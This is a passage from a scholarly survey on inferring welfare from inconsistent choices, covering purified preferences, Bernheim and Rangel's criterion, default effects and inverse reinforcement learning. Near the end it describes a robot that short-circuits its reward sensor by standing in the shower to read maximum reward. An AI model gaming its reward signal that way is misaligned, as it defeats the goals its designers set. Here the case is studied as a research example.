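Hausman defines a preference as the ranking a person arrives at after considering everything she thinks is relevant. He thinks her preferences are good evidence of her welfare when they are well informed, undistorted and concerned with her own good, though he doesn't believe that welfare consists in satisfying them. He answered that we can sometimes tell what Joe would prefer without supposing there is an agent inside him. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then his health and appearance matter more to him than sweets do, and he really prefers the fruit.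 These are claims about the actual Joe, who can confirm or dispute them.

Infante and colleagues tell the story differently. Their Joe cares about his health and appearance, but he also enjoys small pleasures such as a cake when he is hungry, and he thinks people can stick to their resolutions too rigidly. When he sees his waistline in the mirror and isn't hungry, he regrets eating the cake. But if he hadn't had enough money for the cake when he reached the counter, he might equally have regretted having to eat the fruit. If we asked him which of these moods shows his true self, his answer may depend on whether he was at the mirror or the counter.

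Hausman also suggested running experiments that present the options without bias. But psychologists have found pairs of options for which people tend to choose one when they compare the two directly, but put a higher price on the other when they value each separately. Neither method is obviously biased, so it is hard to say which one reveals the true preference.

Hausman and his critics seem to make different assumptions about Joe. Hausman is right if Joe regrets the cake at the counter, while eating it and at the mirror, whereas the critics are right if his regret depends on his surroundings. We could find out by asking him at both the counter and the mirror. The rejoinder therefore limits purification to people whose opinions of their choices are more stable than the choices themselves.

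### Consistency without an inner agent

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, presents a dilemma for anyone who attributes consistent preferences to people who choose inconsistently. If a person actually has these preferences, some of her inconsistent choices must go against her better judgement at the time, and it is hard to believe that this happens in every such case. If she would only have them under better conditions, it is unclear why they should count as hers.

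Defenders of purification can accept that purified preferences are hypothetical, and define them as the preferences of an imaginary person whose attitudes all fit together but who is otherwise as much like the real person as possible. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires taking the fruit, and knows that he is free to take it, but intends to take the cake. These attitudes conflict. If we replace his intention to take the cake with an intention to take the fruit, we remove the conflict and reach Hausman's verdict. We needn't suppose that Joe has an inner agent, or explain how he came by his attitudes. And if preferences are only evidence of what is good for someone, the imaginary Joe's preferences may still be evidence of what is good for the real Joe, even though the imaginary one doesn't exist.

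This seems to me a sufficient answer to the charge that purification rests on bad psychology.

It also leaves the problem that there can be too many ways to make a person's preferences consistent. Joe could resolve the conflict just as well by giving up his intention to stay healthy.

In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) gives an example where the ties are easy to see. Someone is choosing between three flats and wants space, a short commute and nature nearby.

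| Flat | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Medium | Close |
| Medium-sized | Short | Far |
| Large | Long | Medium |

She compares the flats two at a time and prefers whichever has more advantages. The medium-sized flat beats the small one on space and commute, the large flat beats the medium-sized one on space and nature, and the small flat beats the large one on commute and nature, so her preferences are circular.

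We can make her preferences consistent by reversing any one of the three. Reversing her preference for the small flat over the large one gives the ranking large, medium-sized, small. Reversing her preference for the large flat over the medium-sized one gives medium-sized, small, large. Reversing her preference for the medium-sized flat over the small one gives small, large, medium-sized. Each flat comes first in one of these rankings, and each ranking is the one she would reach if she cared only about space, only about her commute, or only about nature. All three are equally close to her actual preferences, so we can't use closeness to choose between them.

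A defender can break such ties with general knowledge, arguing that health is good for most people, so we should keep Joe's intention to stay healthy and change his mind about the cake. That may be sensible advice, but Thoma objects that it relies on a view of Joe's good that doesn't come from Joe. Economists turned to purified preferences because they wanted to defer to people's own views.

### People whose wishes are vague

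Thoma argues that people's wishes are often too vague to settle precise trade-offs. If so, there may be no exact amount of extra commuting that a larger flat is worth to the flat-hunter, however well we know her.

Someone might want a tasteful flat but draw no further distinctions among tasteful ones. We could show her a long row of flats, from clearly tacky to clearly tasteful, each differing from the next by a detail as small as one ornate golden door handle. She is indifferent between any two neighbours, since one door handle can't make a tacky flat tasteful. If her preferences were consistent, she would also be indifferent between the first flat and the last, but she much prefers the last. To become consistent, she would have to draw a line somewhere along the row, and her taste doesn't determine where.

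Trade-offs can be vague too. Suppose the building with the medium-sized flat also has larger ones, and the largest is clearly better than the small flat near nature. According to the standard theory, the flats in that building become preferable at an exact size. For many people, there may only be a range of sizes within which their wishes don't determine which flat is preferable.

Thoma grants for the sake of argument that rational people ought to settle such questions and stick to their answers. The *precision fallacy* is to conclude from this that we can already measure their welfare precisely. Drivers in a new country ought to agree on one side of the road, but it doesn't follow that they ought to choose the left or that they ought to choose the right.

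An economist who commits this fallacy may "correct" choices that did the person no harm. He also has to supply the missing preferences, and Thoma suspects that he often uses his own values. Writers on nudging tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier option, and methods like the doctor's impose a neutral attitude to risk on patients who may have no settled attitude.

The more often inconsistency comes from vagueness, the more of purification this rules out. Thoma offers plausible examples and a hypothesis but no measurements, and she accepts that some inconsistencies have other causes. We can't tell from inconsistent choices alone whether something is keeping a person from acting on a definite wish, or whether her wish is vague and her surroundings determine what she chooses.

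The doctor still has to treat her patient. Infante and colleagues suggest that she could make his answers consistent without claiming to have found his true preferences. They compare her to an economist mapping unemployment, whose model requires one home address for every jobseeker. Some jobseekers have two addresses and others have none, so he assigns each of them one, without claiming that they were mistaken about where they live.

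### Four principles that conflict

In *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) ask what economists must give up when choices depend on context. They define context as the features of a situation that influence a person's choice but have no bearing on which option is better for her. The economist decides which features these are, and the person may disagree. In their example, a politician wins a vote because his supporters artificially raise his profile on social media. The economist thinks the manipulation should matter to the voter, but the voter may regard it as an acceptable way to campaign.

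Once the economist has decided what counts as context, the authors state four axioms:

- *Normative individualism*: one option is better for a person than another only if she chooses it over the other in at least one context, and it is better if she chooses it in every context.
- *Choice context-independence*: she makes the same choices in every context.
- *Normative context-independence*: what is better for her is the same in every context.
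- *Consumer sovereignty*: in each context, what is better for her is what she chooses there.

If the first two axioms hold, so do the others. Suppose a worker chooses the apple over the Mars bar in every context. By normative individualism, the apple is then better for her in every context. So what is better for her doesn't vary with context and always matches her choice.

Now suppose she chooses the apple after lunch and the Mars bar at five o'clock, which violates choice context-independence. Consumer sovereignty implies that the apple is better for her in the first context and the Mars bar in the second. Normative context-independence implies that the same snack is better in both. We have to reject one of these axioms, and normative individualism doesn't help us decide which, because she picks each snack in one context.

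Economists who purify preferences reject consumer sovereignty, so they must say which of a person's inconsistent choices was the mistake. Harrison and Ross reject it too, but they estimate people's attitudes to risk from simple laboratory choices and use the estimates to judge, for instance, which insurance people should buy. They see the economist as a consultant whose client has agreed to be judged this way. Sugden keeps consumer sovereignty and gives up on a stable measure of welfare. He asks whether people have more opportunities, and treats each person as responsible for all her choices, consistent or not. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev worry that this treats choices caused by addiction or aggressive marketing like any others. Kahneman proposed measuring how good people's experiences feel, which keeps only normative context-independence. On his view, a policy that gives people more good experiences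 is worth pursuing even if they don't describe themselves as happier.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev also compare the problem to an election in which the voters are the same person in different contexts. If the worker after lunch and the worker at five o'clock each have a vote, an economist who counts only the first lets the after-lunch self dictate the result. Earlier work suggests that combining such votes may be possible only when the selves don't disagree very much.

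Bernheim and Rangel offer another way out, which is to rank one option above another only when a person's choices between them don't conflict. Thoma defends this approach by identifying a person's interests with her desires for features of the options, such as health, taste and a low price, rather than with a ranking of the options themselves. People form a ranking only when they have to choose. An option that someone picks in every context probably serves her desires better than the alternatives. If her choices vary, her desires may not determine which option is better. This account doesn't assume an inner agent, but it still allows for mistakes. For example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who avoids mince pies because she thinks they contain meat is choosing badly by her own standards.

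Thoma admits that correcting the vegetarian would still be paternalism, though only about the means to her ends. Some people oppose paternalism because they think we should respect a person's judgement about what is good for her even when it is wrong. It isn't obvious why they should be more willing to overrule her judgement about how to achieve it.

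## How much can be learned from choices that contradict each other?

A person whose choices conflict over one pair of options may choose consistently between another pair. A worker who orders an apple after lunch and a Mars bar at five o'clock may refuse liquorice at any hour. So even economists who doubt that her preferences are consistent overall can learn something from her choices. How much they learn depends on what they are willing to assume about why her choices conflict.

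### Ranking only what she never reverses

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) assume almost nothing about why a person's choices contradict each other. They describe each choice by its menu and its frame, and call the frame an "ancillary condition". They then treat *x* as better for a person than *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the frame and whatever else is on the menu.

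Suppose a student, Nora, behaves like the typical student in the coffee-mug experiment. She values the mug at $3 when she chooses between it and cash, but at $7 when she already owns it and someone offers to buy it.

| Sum on offer | Nora as a chooser | Nora as a seller | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Takes the mug | Keeps the mug | The mug is better |
| $5 | Takes the $5 | Keeps the mug | None |
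| $8 | Takes the $8 | Takes the $8 | The $8 is better |

By this criterion, the mug is better for Nora than any sum below $3 and worse than any sum above $7. For sums in between, neither is better. If her flatmate breaks the mug, $8 would compensate her and $2 would not, but the criterion doesn't settle whether $5 would. Bernheim and Rangel define a pair of limits like this for any change in someone's circumstances, instead of the single figure economists normally calculate.

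A ranking is useless if it is circular. Suppose we say *x* is better than *y* only if a person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. This ranking is never circular, however erratic the person is. If *x* were better than *y*, *y* better than *z*, and *z* better than *x*, then from a menu of all three she couldn't choose *y* because *x* is there, *z* because *y* is there, or *x* because *z* is there. But she has to choose something, so the circle is impossible.

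The proof depends on knowing what the dinner guest from the first section would do if offered all three options. She took an apple over an orange, an orange over nothing, and nothing over an apple. If she takes the apple when offered all three, then the apple is better for her than the orange, and the orange is better for her than nothing. The apple and nothing remain unranked, since she has turned down each for the other.

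No criterion can rank more options than Bernheim and Rangel's without overruling some of the person's choices. If another criterion ranked *x* above *y* and theirs did not, the person must at some point have chosen *y* when *x* was available, and the other criterion would imply that she should have chosen *x*.

### What the criterion leaves open

Because the criterion never overrules a choice, it often gives no answer where people most want one. Bernheim and Rangel point out that the welfare effect of changing only the frame is always ambiguous. The cafeteria director wants to know whether to put the fruit or the cake at the front. Her customers choose from the same menu either way, and they were willing to choose whatever they take under each display, so neither display can be unambiguously better.

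They also prove that a competitive market is efficient even if its customers' choices are wildly inconsistent, provided that firms maximise profit, there are none of the usual market failures such as pollution, and every choice counts as evidence of the customer's interests. "Efficient" here means that no feasible alternative is unambiguously better for everyone. This is a fairly easy test for a market to pass, because whatever a shopper buys can't be unambiguously worse for her than anything else she could have afforded.

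Contradictory choices can leave very wide gaps in what Bernheim and Rangel's criterion can rank. In a standard model of impatience, a person gives today's pleasures their full value and counts anything later at, say, 95 per cent. Suppose he is offered a treat worth 100 on day 31. If he had to make a final decision on day 1, he would give it up only for something worth more than 95 that day. But suppose instead that each day he is offered a smaller treat that he can take at once in place of the later one. On day 30 he will take anything worth more than 95. On day 29 he foresees this, so he will take anything worth more than 95 per cent of 95, which is about 90. By the same reasoning, he will settle for 22 on day 1. Because a sequence of offers can lead him to take 22 when he could have waited for 100, the criterion doesn't rank the 100 above the 22. Bernheim and Rangel accept that with figures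 like these, their criterion may help with short-term procrastination but not with saving for retirement.

This also depends on what counts as a frame. Erna's polite refusal of the last apple showed that an observer can remove any inconsistency by redescribing the options. To separate features of the option from features of the frame, Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would change if a planner chose on the person's behalf. A red car is still red if a planner picks it, so its colour belongs to the option, but "chosen by Nora on Tuesday" would no longer be true, so that belongs to the frame.

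*Decisions with Endogenous Frames* argues, against Bernheim and Rangel, that frames matter for welfare. If Nora feels a real pang when she gives up a mug, then $5 with the pang is a worse outcome than $5 without it, so her two valuations of the mug don't conflict. Bernheim and Rangel anticipated this objection and answered that economists may draw the line between options and frames wherever they like, and that the method will still work. It will, but two economists who draw the line in different places may reach different conclusions about Nora.

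### Throwing out suspect choices

An economist can make the ranking more precise by leaving some choices out, since removing a choice can't create a conflict and may remove one. If he ignores Nora's choices as a seller, he will conclude that the mug is worth exactly $3 to her, and if he ignores her choices as a chooser, he will conclude that it is worth exactly $7. As with the students in the experiment, her choices don't show which value is right.

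He might ask Nora in which situation she would rather decide. Bernheim and Rangel argue that this doesn't help, because her answer is just one more choice. It can't remove a conflict unless he lets it overrule her other choices, and he would need a reason to give it that authority. If he asked her to choose whether it should have that authority, he would need a reason to trust that choice too, and so on.

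An online gambler may lock his account on Monday and regret it on Saturday. He may judge better away from temptation, but some people think we appreciate a reward properly only when it is near. Having him decide in advance which of his choices should count can't settle this neutrally, because he would make that decision away from temptation too.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore look beyond the choices themselves for evidence that the person misunderstood her options. In one of their examples, a man picks *x* when someone describes the options aloud and *y* when part of the description is in writing. We can't tell from the choices alone which one to trust. But if we learn that the room was dark, or that he is blind, we should trust the choice of *x*. A brain scan showing damage to his visual system would be equally good evidence.

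By one definition, a choice is a mistake if it is made in a suspect situation and conflicts with the person's choices in situations that aren't suspect. American visitors to Britain sometimes look left, see no cars and step out in front of traffic from the right. They don't want to be run over, and when they notice the traffic they wait. Their error is about what will happen if they step off the kerb, so an economist can correct it without questioning their aims. A vegetarian who avoids mince pies because she thinks they contain meat makes the same kind of mistake.

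Addiction is more contentious. Bernheim and Rangel cite evidence that repeated use of a drug damages the brain's system for predicting rewards, so that it malfunctions near things the person associates with the drug. They would ignore what addicts choose in those surroundings and rely on choices made elsewhere, such as a decision to limit their own later choices. An economist who doubted the neuroscience would have to include the ignored choices. For people with dementia, nearly every choice may be suspect, and Bernheim and Rangel would then use the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound, which they acknowledge is paternalism.

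Bernheim and Rangel also consider dropping choices because they don't fit a coherent pattern, even without evidence that the person misunderstood anything. For the impatient man, that would mean ignoring decisions he makes in stages and keeping those he makes all at once. Over an ordinary budget, the best plan for him is then the one he would commit to on day 1. But any choice is coherent on its own, and Bernheim and Rangel have no general rule for how wide a pattern has to be.

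None of this narrows the range for Nora, because in both situations she sees the mug and the price and understands the offer. Unless someone finds that sellers or choosers misperceive what is on offer, the mug is still worth somewhere between $3 and $7 to her.

### Assuming how the frame works

Instead of discarding choices, an economist can try to explain them with a model of how the frame affects people. Salant and Rubinstein (2008) set out a general theory of this in *(A, f)*, where a person's choice depends on both the menu *A* and the frame *f*. They ask when a single ranking can account for everything she might choose. For every menu, the options she would pick under at least one frame must be exactly those that nothing else on the menu ranks above.

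There is such a ranking for Nora. It puts the mug above $2 and below $8, but doesn't rank it against $4 or $6. As with the students, indifference can't explain the gap.

But two people with the same ranking may behave quite differently. Suppose one bank customer always keeps the default account, while another distrusts banks and always switches. Each takes every account under some frame, so they have the same ranking, which places no account above any other. A bank could not use that ranking to predict what either customer would do if it changed the default. This is why Salant and Rubinstein think economists often need a detailed model of the frame even when they can find a ranking that fits.

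With a model of how a person chooses, we can work backwards from her choices to the preferences that could have produced them. Suppose an employee keeps her default pension fund unless she likes another one enough to fill in a form. If she leaves fund B for fund A, she prefers A. If she would keep whichever fund she was given, she might prefer either, but not by enough to fill in the form.

Now suppose she never opened the envelope. She would still keep whichever fund she was given, but she might care a great deal which one it was, and the wrong default could leave her without a comfortable retirement. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, point out that conclusions about welfare often depend, as here, on a choice between models that are hard to tell apart by observation. They also note that in some cases even a complete model of behaviour isn't enough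 to recover what people prefer.

### Betting on tails

Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, describe economists' traditional assumption as "100 percent rationality". They think economists can relax it and infer from people's choices both what they want and where they go wrong, but only by making other assumptions.

Imagine a fair coin has come up heads three times in a row. A man can bet on heads and win $10 if he is right, or bet on tails and win $9. He bets on tails. Each bet wins half the time, so no attitude to risk could explain why he chooses the smaller prize. If he cares only about the money, he must believe tails is now more likely, an error called the gambler's fallacy. But he may know the odds perfectly well and simply enjoy betting that a streak will end. In that case he gave up $1 of possible winnings for some fun and made no mistake.

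How we explain a person's bets also affects what else we can infer about them. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin imagine someone who has just seen six heads in a row. She chooses to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, she chooses the reverse. If she believes that the run is about to end, she is attaching blueberries to the result she thinks more likely, so she prefers blueberries. If we instead explain her earlier money bets by a taste for betting money on changes, we can't infer which berry she prefers.

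Kőszegi and Rabin favour the gambler's fallacy as an explanation because it is simpler and helps make sense of behaviour in other situations. It is easy to agree with them about coins, because we already know the true odds and a taste for betting on changes would be odd. But we have no true value to compare Nora's choices about her mug with, and a dislike of giving things up isn't odd.

### What defaults can show about a group

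The reasoning so far requires knowing what one person would choose under each frame, but an economist usually sees each person choose once. Goldin and Reck's method needs only one choice from each person because it yields conclusions about the group, not about individuals.

Suppose an employer offers two plans, A and B, and decides at random which one will be each employee's default. When the default is B, 40 per cent choose A. When the default is A, 90 per cent end up with A and the other 10 per cent switch to B. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

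- *Frame separability*: the default doesn't affect which plan an employee would prefer to have.
- *Frame exogeneity*: the employees who get one default are no different, on the whole, from those who get the other. Random assignment guarantees this.
- *The consistency principle*: an employee who would choose the same plan under both defaults prefers that plan.
- *Frame monotonicity*: nobody is contrary enough to choose a plan only when it isn't the default.

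The 40 per cent who switched from B to A would also have kept A if they had started with it, since none of them is contrary. So 40 per cent of all employees would choose A under either default. By the same reasoning, 10 per cent would choose B under either default, and the remaining 50 per cent would keep whatever they were given. Of the half who choose consistently, 80 per cent (0.4 / 0.5) prefer A. In general, if the share choosing A is *p* when B is the default and *q* when A is, the share of consistent choosers who prefer A is *p* / (*p* + 1 − *q*).

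We can't tell whether the half who follow the default prefer A or B. The share of the workforce that prefers A could therefore be anywhere from 40 per cent (if everyone in that half prefers B) to 90 per cent (if they all prefer A).

These results are weaker if some employees are contrary. At least 80 per cent of consistent choosers must still prefer A, but the share of the whole workforce that prefers A could now be as low as 30 per cent. That would happen if the 10 per cent who turned down A as a default were all contrary. Contrary employees would then also account for 10 percentage points of the share who switched to A, leaving only 30 per cent who consistently favour it.

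### Guessing about the people who follow the default

The figure for the whole workforce would be 80 per cent if default-followers had the same preferences as everyone else, but Goldin and Reck think they often don't. If people switch away from the default only when a lot is at stake, and those who prefer A tend to care more about the choice than those who prefer B, then people who prefer A will be over-represented among the consistent choosers.

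One remedy is to compare people who are alike in other ways. If default-followers tend to be young and badly paid, the economist can estimate their preferences from young, badly paid employees who choose consistently. This works if default-followers want the same things as consistent choosers who are like them in the ways he can observe.

A second remedy is to change how easily people are swayed without changing what they want, perhaps by giving them more time to decide. Goldin and Reck use an invented example of a company that asks its customers for permission to use their data. At first, 40 per cent give permission if they have to opt in and 65 per cent if they have to opt out. When the decision is made easier, the figures are 45 and 50 per cent. The share of customers who choose the same way under either default rises from 75 to 95 per cent, but the share who give permission under both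 rises only from 40 to 45. So only a quarter of the newly consistent customers want to share their data, compared with just over half of those who were consistent from the start. The economist still has to guess what the other 5 per cent want, because they follow the default even when the decision is easier.

Goldin and Reck apply their method to the pension records that Madrian and Shea studied, in which 49 per cent of new employees joined when they had to sign up and 86 per cent when enrolment was automatic. Given the four assumptions, 63.2 per cent of employees would have chosen the same way under both rules, and 77.7 per cent of these wanted to join. The share of the whole workforce who wanted to join could lie anywhere between the two enrolment rates.

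To narrow this range, Goldin and Reck compare employees of the same age, sex, race and pay band, and estimate that 71 per cent of the default-followers, and 75 per cent of the whole workforce, wanted to join. When they instead assume that employees override the default only if enough is at stake for them, the estimates fall to 56 and 69 per cent. Both results support automatic enrolment if the employer wants to give most people what they prefer. But because both come from the same enrolment records, the 15-point gap between the estimates for default-followers is entirely due to the assumptions.

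The consistency principle may also be false here. Someone too short-sighted to save for old age might turn down the pension under both rules, and the method would count this as her preference. Among employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, Goldin and Reck find that most of the consistent choosers chose not to join. They may have been short-sighted, or they may have expected to leave within two years, in which case they would have lost the employer's contributions. The groups keenest to join also tended to stay at the firm, which gives some support to the second explanation. But members of those groups might also have been more patient, which would fit the first.

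The method is least informative when the frame has a strong effect and opinion is divided. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev describe an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman asked people how to respond to a disease that was expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. When the description gave the number of people saved, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. When it gave the number who would die, 22 per cent did. Under Goldin and Reck's assumptions, half of the respondents would choose the same programme under either description, and 44 per cent of that half preferred the certain one. Among all respondents, the share who preferred it lies between 22 and 72 per cent, so we can't say which programme a majority preferred.

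### Should economists try to look behind choices?

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer would object to much of this. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), they argue that when an economist says an option is better for someone, he means only that she would choose it. They think a therapist or a philosopher can reasonably ask whether the option would make her happy or serve her deeper aims, but they place that question outside economics. They also argue that brain scans cannot refute an economic model, because the model describes only choices.

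This position is attractive because an economist who claims to know what people really want can easily attribute his own values to them. Bernheim and Rangel share this concern, and *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, a later paper by Bernheim, warns against relying on assumptions about people's underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify. Unlike Gul and Pesendorfer, Bernheim and Rangel allow evidence from psychology and neuroscience, but only to decide which choices to count, never as a substitute for choices.

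The main difficulty for Gul and Pesendorfer is that "what she would choose" has no single answer when Nora's choices conflict. As a seller, she would choose the mug over $5, but as a chooser, she would choose $5 over the mug. They could say that a seller and a chooser face different options, so her choices don't conflict, or they could leave the mug and the $5 unranked. But they would have to decide whether the options are the same, and Nora's choices don't settle that. Economists who rely only on choices therefore still have to make judgements about what matters to people.

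Defining "worse off" to mean only "without something they would have chosen" would also change what economists' advice means. As Kőszegi and Rabin observe, economists teach millions of students that interfering with free exchange makes people worse off, because they assume people tend to choose what is best for them. Under the new definition, the lesson would be true by definition, and a government that wanted to ban cigarettes could accept it and still ban them.

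Rubinstein and Salant, writing in the same volume as Gul and Pesendorfer, treat preferences as attitudes that people can have even when they have no choice to make. Someone can prefer summer to winter even if nobody offers her a choice of seasons. So it makes sense to talk about preferences that go beyond choice, but Gul and Pesendorfer could accept this and still say that economists should leave the study of such preferences to others.

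They may be right about how economists should divide the work with psychologists, but the employer still has to set a default for the pension. Telling her that the better default is the one her employees would choose doesn't help, because many of them will keep whichever one she sets.

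## Why can behaviour alone not separate preferences from rationality?

All the economists' methods for learning from inconsistent choices need an assumption about why people choose as they do. Observing more choices doesn't remove this need. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even an observer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation couldn't work out from this alone what she wants, or how well she pursues it.

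### Planners and rewards

Their proof starts from a simple model of a person's surroundings. It lists the states she could be in and the actions she could take, names a starting state, and gives the probability that each action will lead from one state to another. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this a Markov decision process, and normally it also includes a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann leave the reward out, because it is what the observer is trying to find. They then make three terms from the first section precise:

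- A *reward function* gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1.
- A *policy* picks one action for each state.
- A *planner* is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy.

A person with planner *p* and reward function *R* follows the policy *p*(*R*). An observer who knows her policy *π* looks for a pair (*p*, *R*) such that *p*(*R*) = *π*. Such a pair is a *decomposition* of her policy.

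The model can describe even someone whose choices depend on what happened yesterday, because a state can include her whole history. It also assumes that the observer knows her policy perfectly from the start. He can already predict everything she would do, even if someone threatened or tricked her, so he would learn nothing more by watching her.

Theorem 1 states that for every policy *π* and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = *π*. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that returns *π* whatever reward function it receives.

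A person's behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function. A man who saves for forty years and retires in comfort may have wanted to be poor, if his planner, the process that turns his reward function into actions, makes him save regardless of what he wants. His behaviour does rule out some planners, such as one that always spends everything, but any planner that would produce his behaviour from at least one reward function is still possible.

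The theorem holds because a planner specifies what a person would do given any set of wants she could have, and she has only one. We can see what she does given those wants, but not what she would have done given others. If her behaviour changes, either her wants or her way of pursuing them may have changed.

### An apple at noon and a chocolate bar at five

Suppose Clara can have an apple or a chocolate bar at noon, and again at five o'clock. She always takes the apple at noon and the chocolate at five. This describes her whole policy, because there are only two states (noon and five o'clock) and two actions.

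Armstrong and Mindermann give three decompositions that fit any policy. The first combines a "greedy" planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever Clara does and 0 to everything else. The second reverses both parts, combining an "anti-greedy" planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. The third uses the "indifferent" planner from the proof, which ignores the reward function, so we can set every reward to 0.

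None of these sounds much like a person, but two others do. Clara may love apples and give in to temptation at five, in which case her planner picks the snack with the higher reward at noon but takes the chocolate at five whatever the rewards. Or she may love chocolate and restrain herself at noon, perhaps because her colleagues are watching. Her planner then takes the apple at noon whatever the rewards and picks the snack with the higher reward at five.

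| Explanation | Noon: apple, chocolate | Five: apple, chocolate | What her choices cost her | How to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes whatever she does (greedy) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | Leave her alone |
| She dislikes whatever she does (anti-greedy) | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | 2 | Swap the two snacks |
| She doesn't care (indifferent) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | Nothing would help or harm her |
| She loves apples and is tempted at five | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | Keep chocolate away from her at five |
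| She loves chocolate and restrains herself at noon | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | Encourage her to have chocolate at noon |

All five explanations predict the same two choices, but the right way to help Clara depends on which one is true. A friend who thinks she is an apple lover would take away her afternoon chocolate. If she is really a chocolate lover, that chocolate is the only snack she enjoys all day.

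One more observation would not settle the matter. Suppose Clara locks up the afternoon's chocolate at noon. She may be an apple lover guarding against temptation, but she may also be a chocolate lover who restrains herself at noon and locks it up for the same reason that she takes the apple. Most of us would still find one of these explanations more believable, especially if we knew Clara, but we would be relying on our sense of what people are like.

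### How badly could a helper do?

A policy's *regret* under a given reward function is how much less total reward it earns than the best available policy. The table shows the regret of Clara's own policy. We can also consider the regret of a machine that chooses for her without knowing which reward function is hers.

Armstrong and Mindermann take their answer from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). The robots in that paper observe rewards that may be wrong. One house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. The true reward for staying in the shower may be low, but if the robot bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes may be the false one. Clara's behaviour poses a similar problem, because unknown biases may have distorted what it shows about her wants.

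If the machine can't rule out any reward function, then whenever *R* is possible, so is its reverse, −*R*. Let *R* be the reward function with the largest gap between the best possible total, *M*, and the worst, *m*. If the machine's policy earns *v*, its regret is *M* − *v*. Under −*R*, every total changes sign, so the best possible total is −*m*, the policy earns −*v*, and its regret is *v* − *m*. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Since *M* − *m* is the most regret any policy could have, every policy risks at least half of the maximum. Everitt and colleagues use rewards from 0 to 1, so they reverse them by taking 1 − *R*, but the reasoning is the same.

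Suppose the machine orders both of Clara's snacks. The most is at stake when, each time, one snack is worth 1 to her and the other −1. The best total is then 2 and the worst is −2, so the maximum regret is 4. If the machine orders what she usually has, its regret is 0 if she likes those snacks and 4 if she dislikes them. Any other fixed order would also have a regret of 4 for some reward function. If the machine tosses a coin each time, its average total is 0 and its average regret is 2, whichever snacks she likes. No policy can guarantee a lower average regret. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar result, including a case with two states, either of which may be the only one that matters. The best policy in that case is to alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

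Choosing Clara's food by tossing a coin would be absurd, which shows how pessimistic the assumptions are. The bound describes the worst case, however unlikely, and treats every reward function as possible, including one on which she dislikes everything she chooses. If the machine could assume that each of her choices has a three-in-four chance of being right for her, copying her would lead to an average loss of 1, compared with 2 for the coin. But it couldn't learn that probability by watching her.

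Everitt and colleagues call their own theorem "not surprising", because if any corruption is possible, the rewards a robot sees have effectively no connection with the true ones. They conclude that researchers should state precisely how the two are connected. But they also prove that robots can suffer nearly the maximum regret under strong simplifying assumptions, even when the robots try to allow for the corruption.

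### Watching a rational agent in more places

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning knew from the start that the same behaviour can fit many reward functions. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. In every state, the policy's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action. A state's value is the total reward from following the policy from there on, with later rewards discounted. Each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the rewards. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, because every state then has the same value.

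Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some of this ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Both sets of rewards describe the same preferences in different units, like counting money in dollars or cents.

Other ambiguity matters, but an experimenter can reduce it. Suppose a mouse in a maze always runs left, where there is cheese and water. It may want either one. If the experimenter moves the water to the right and the mouse follows, it wanted the water more. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can arrange the environment freely needs only a small number of experiments to recover any non-constant reward function, apart from its units. A later paper, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), also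 uses several tasks to overcome the ambiguity, aiming to learn rewards that apply to new tasks.

These methods work because they assume the mouse behaves optimally. If it might make mistakes, the second maze doesn't settle what it wants. It may want the cheese and be bad at following smells, or it may run towards anything damp without benefiting from it. We can treat all the mazes as parts of one large environment, and Theorem 1 then applies to the mouse's behaviour across all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat their problem as a separate kind of ambiguity, which may remain even after we watch the agent in many tasks.

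### Impatience or dislike?

Economists have found a related ambiguity even when they assume people choose optimally. They call a model *identified* if the data can distinguish it from every alternative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes identification as the defining challenge for economists who work with data from outside the laboratory.

In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), Magnac and Thesmar studied models of people who choose repeatedly among a few options and look ahead to the consequences. In these models, a discount factor between 0 and 1 measures how much people care about the future. Their tastes also vary randomly from one occasion to the next, in ways the economist can't observe.

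Suppose a student studies on half her evenings and goes out on the other half. Going out is worth 0 to her, the better exam results from an evening's study are worth 10 to her later, and her changing moods favour each option equally often. The two options must then be equally attractive on average, so the immediate value of an evening's study plus the discounted 10 must equal 0.

| Discount factor | Immediate value of an evening's study |
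|---|---|
| 0.9 | −9 |
| 0.5 | −5 |
| 0 | 0 |

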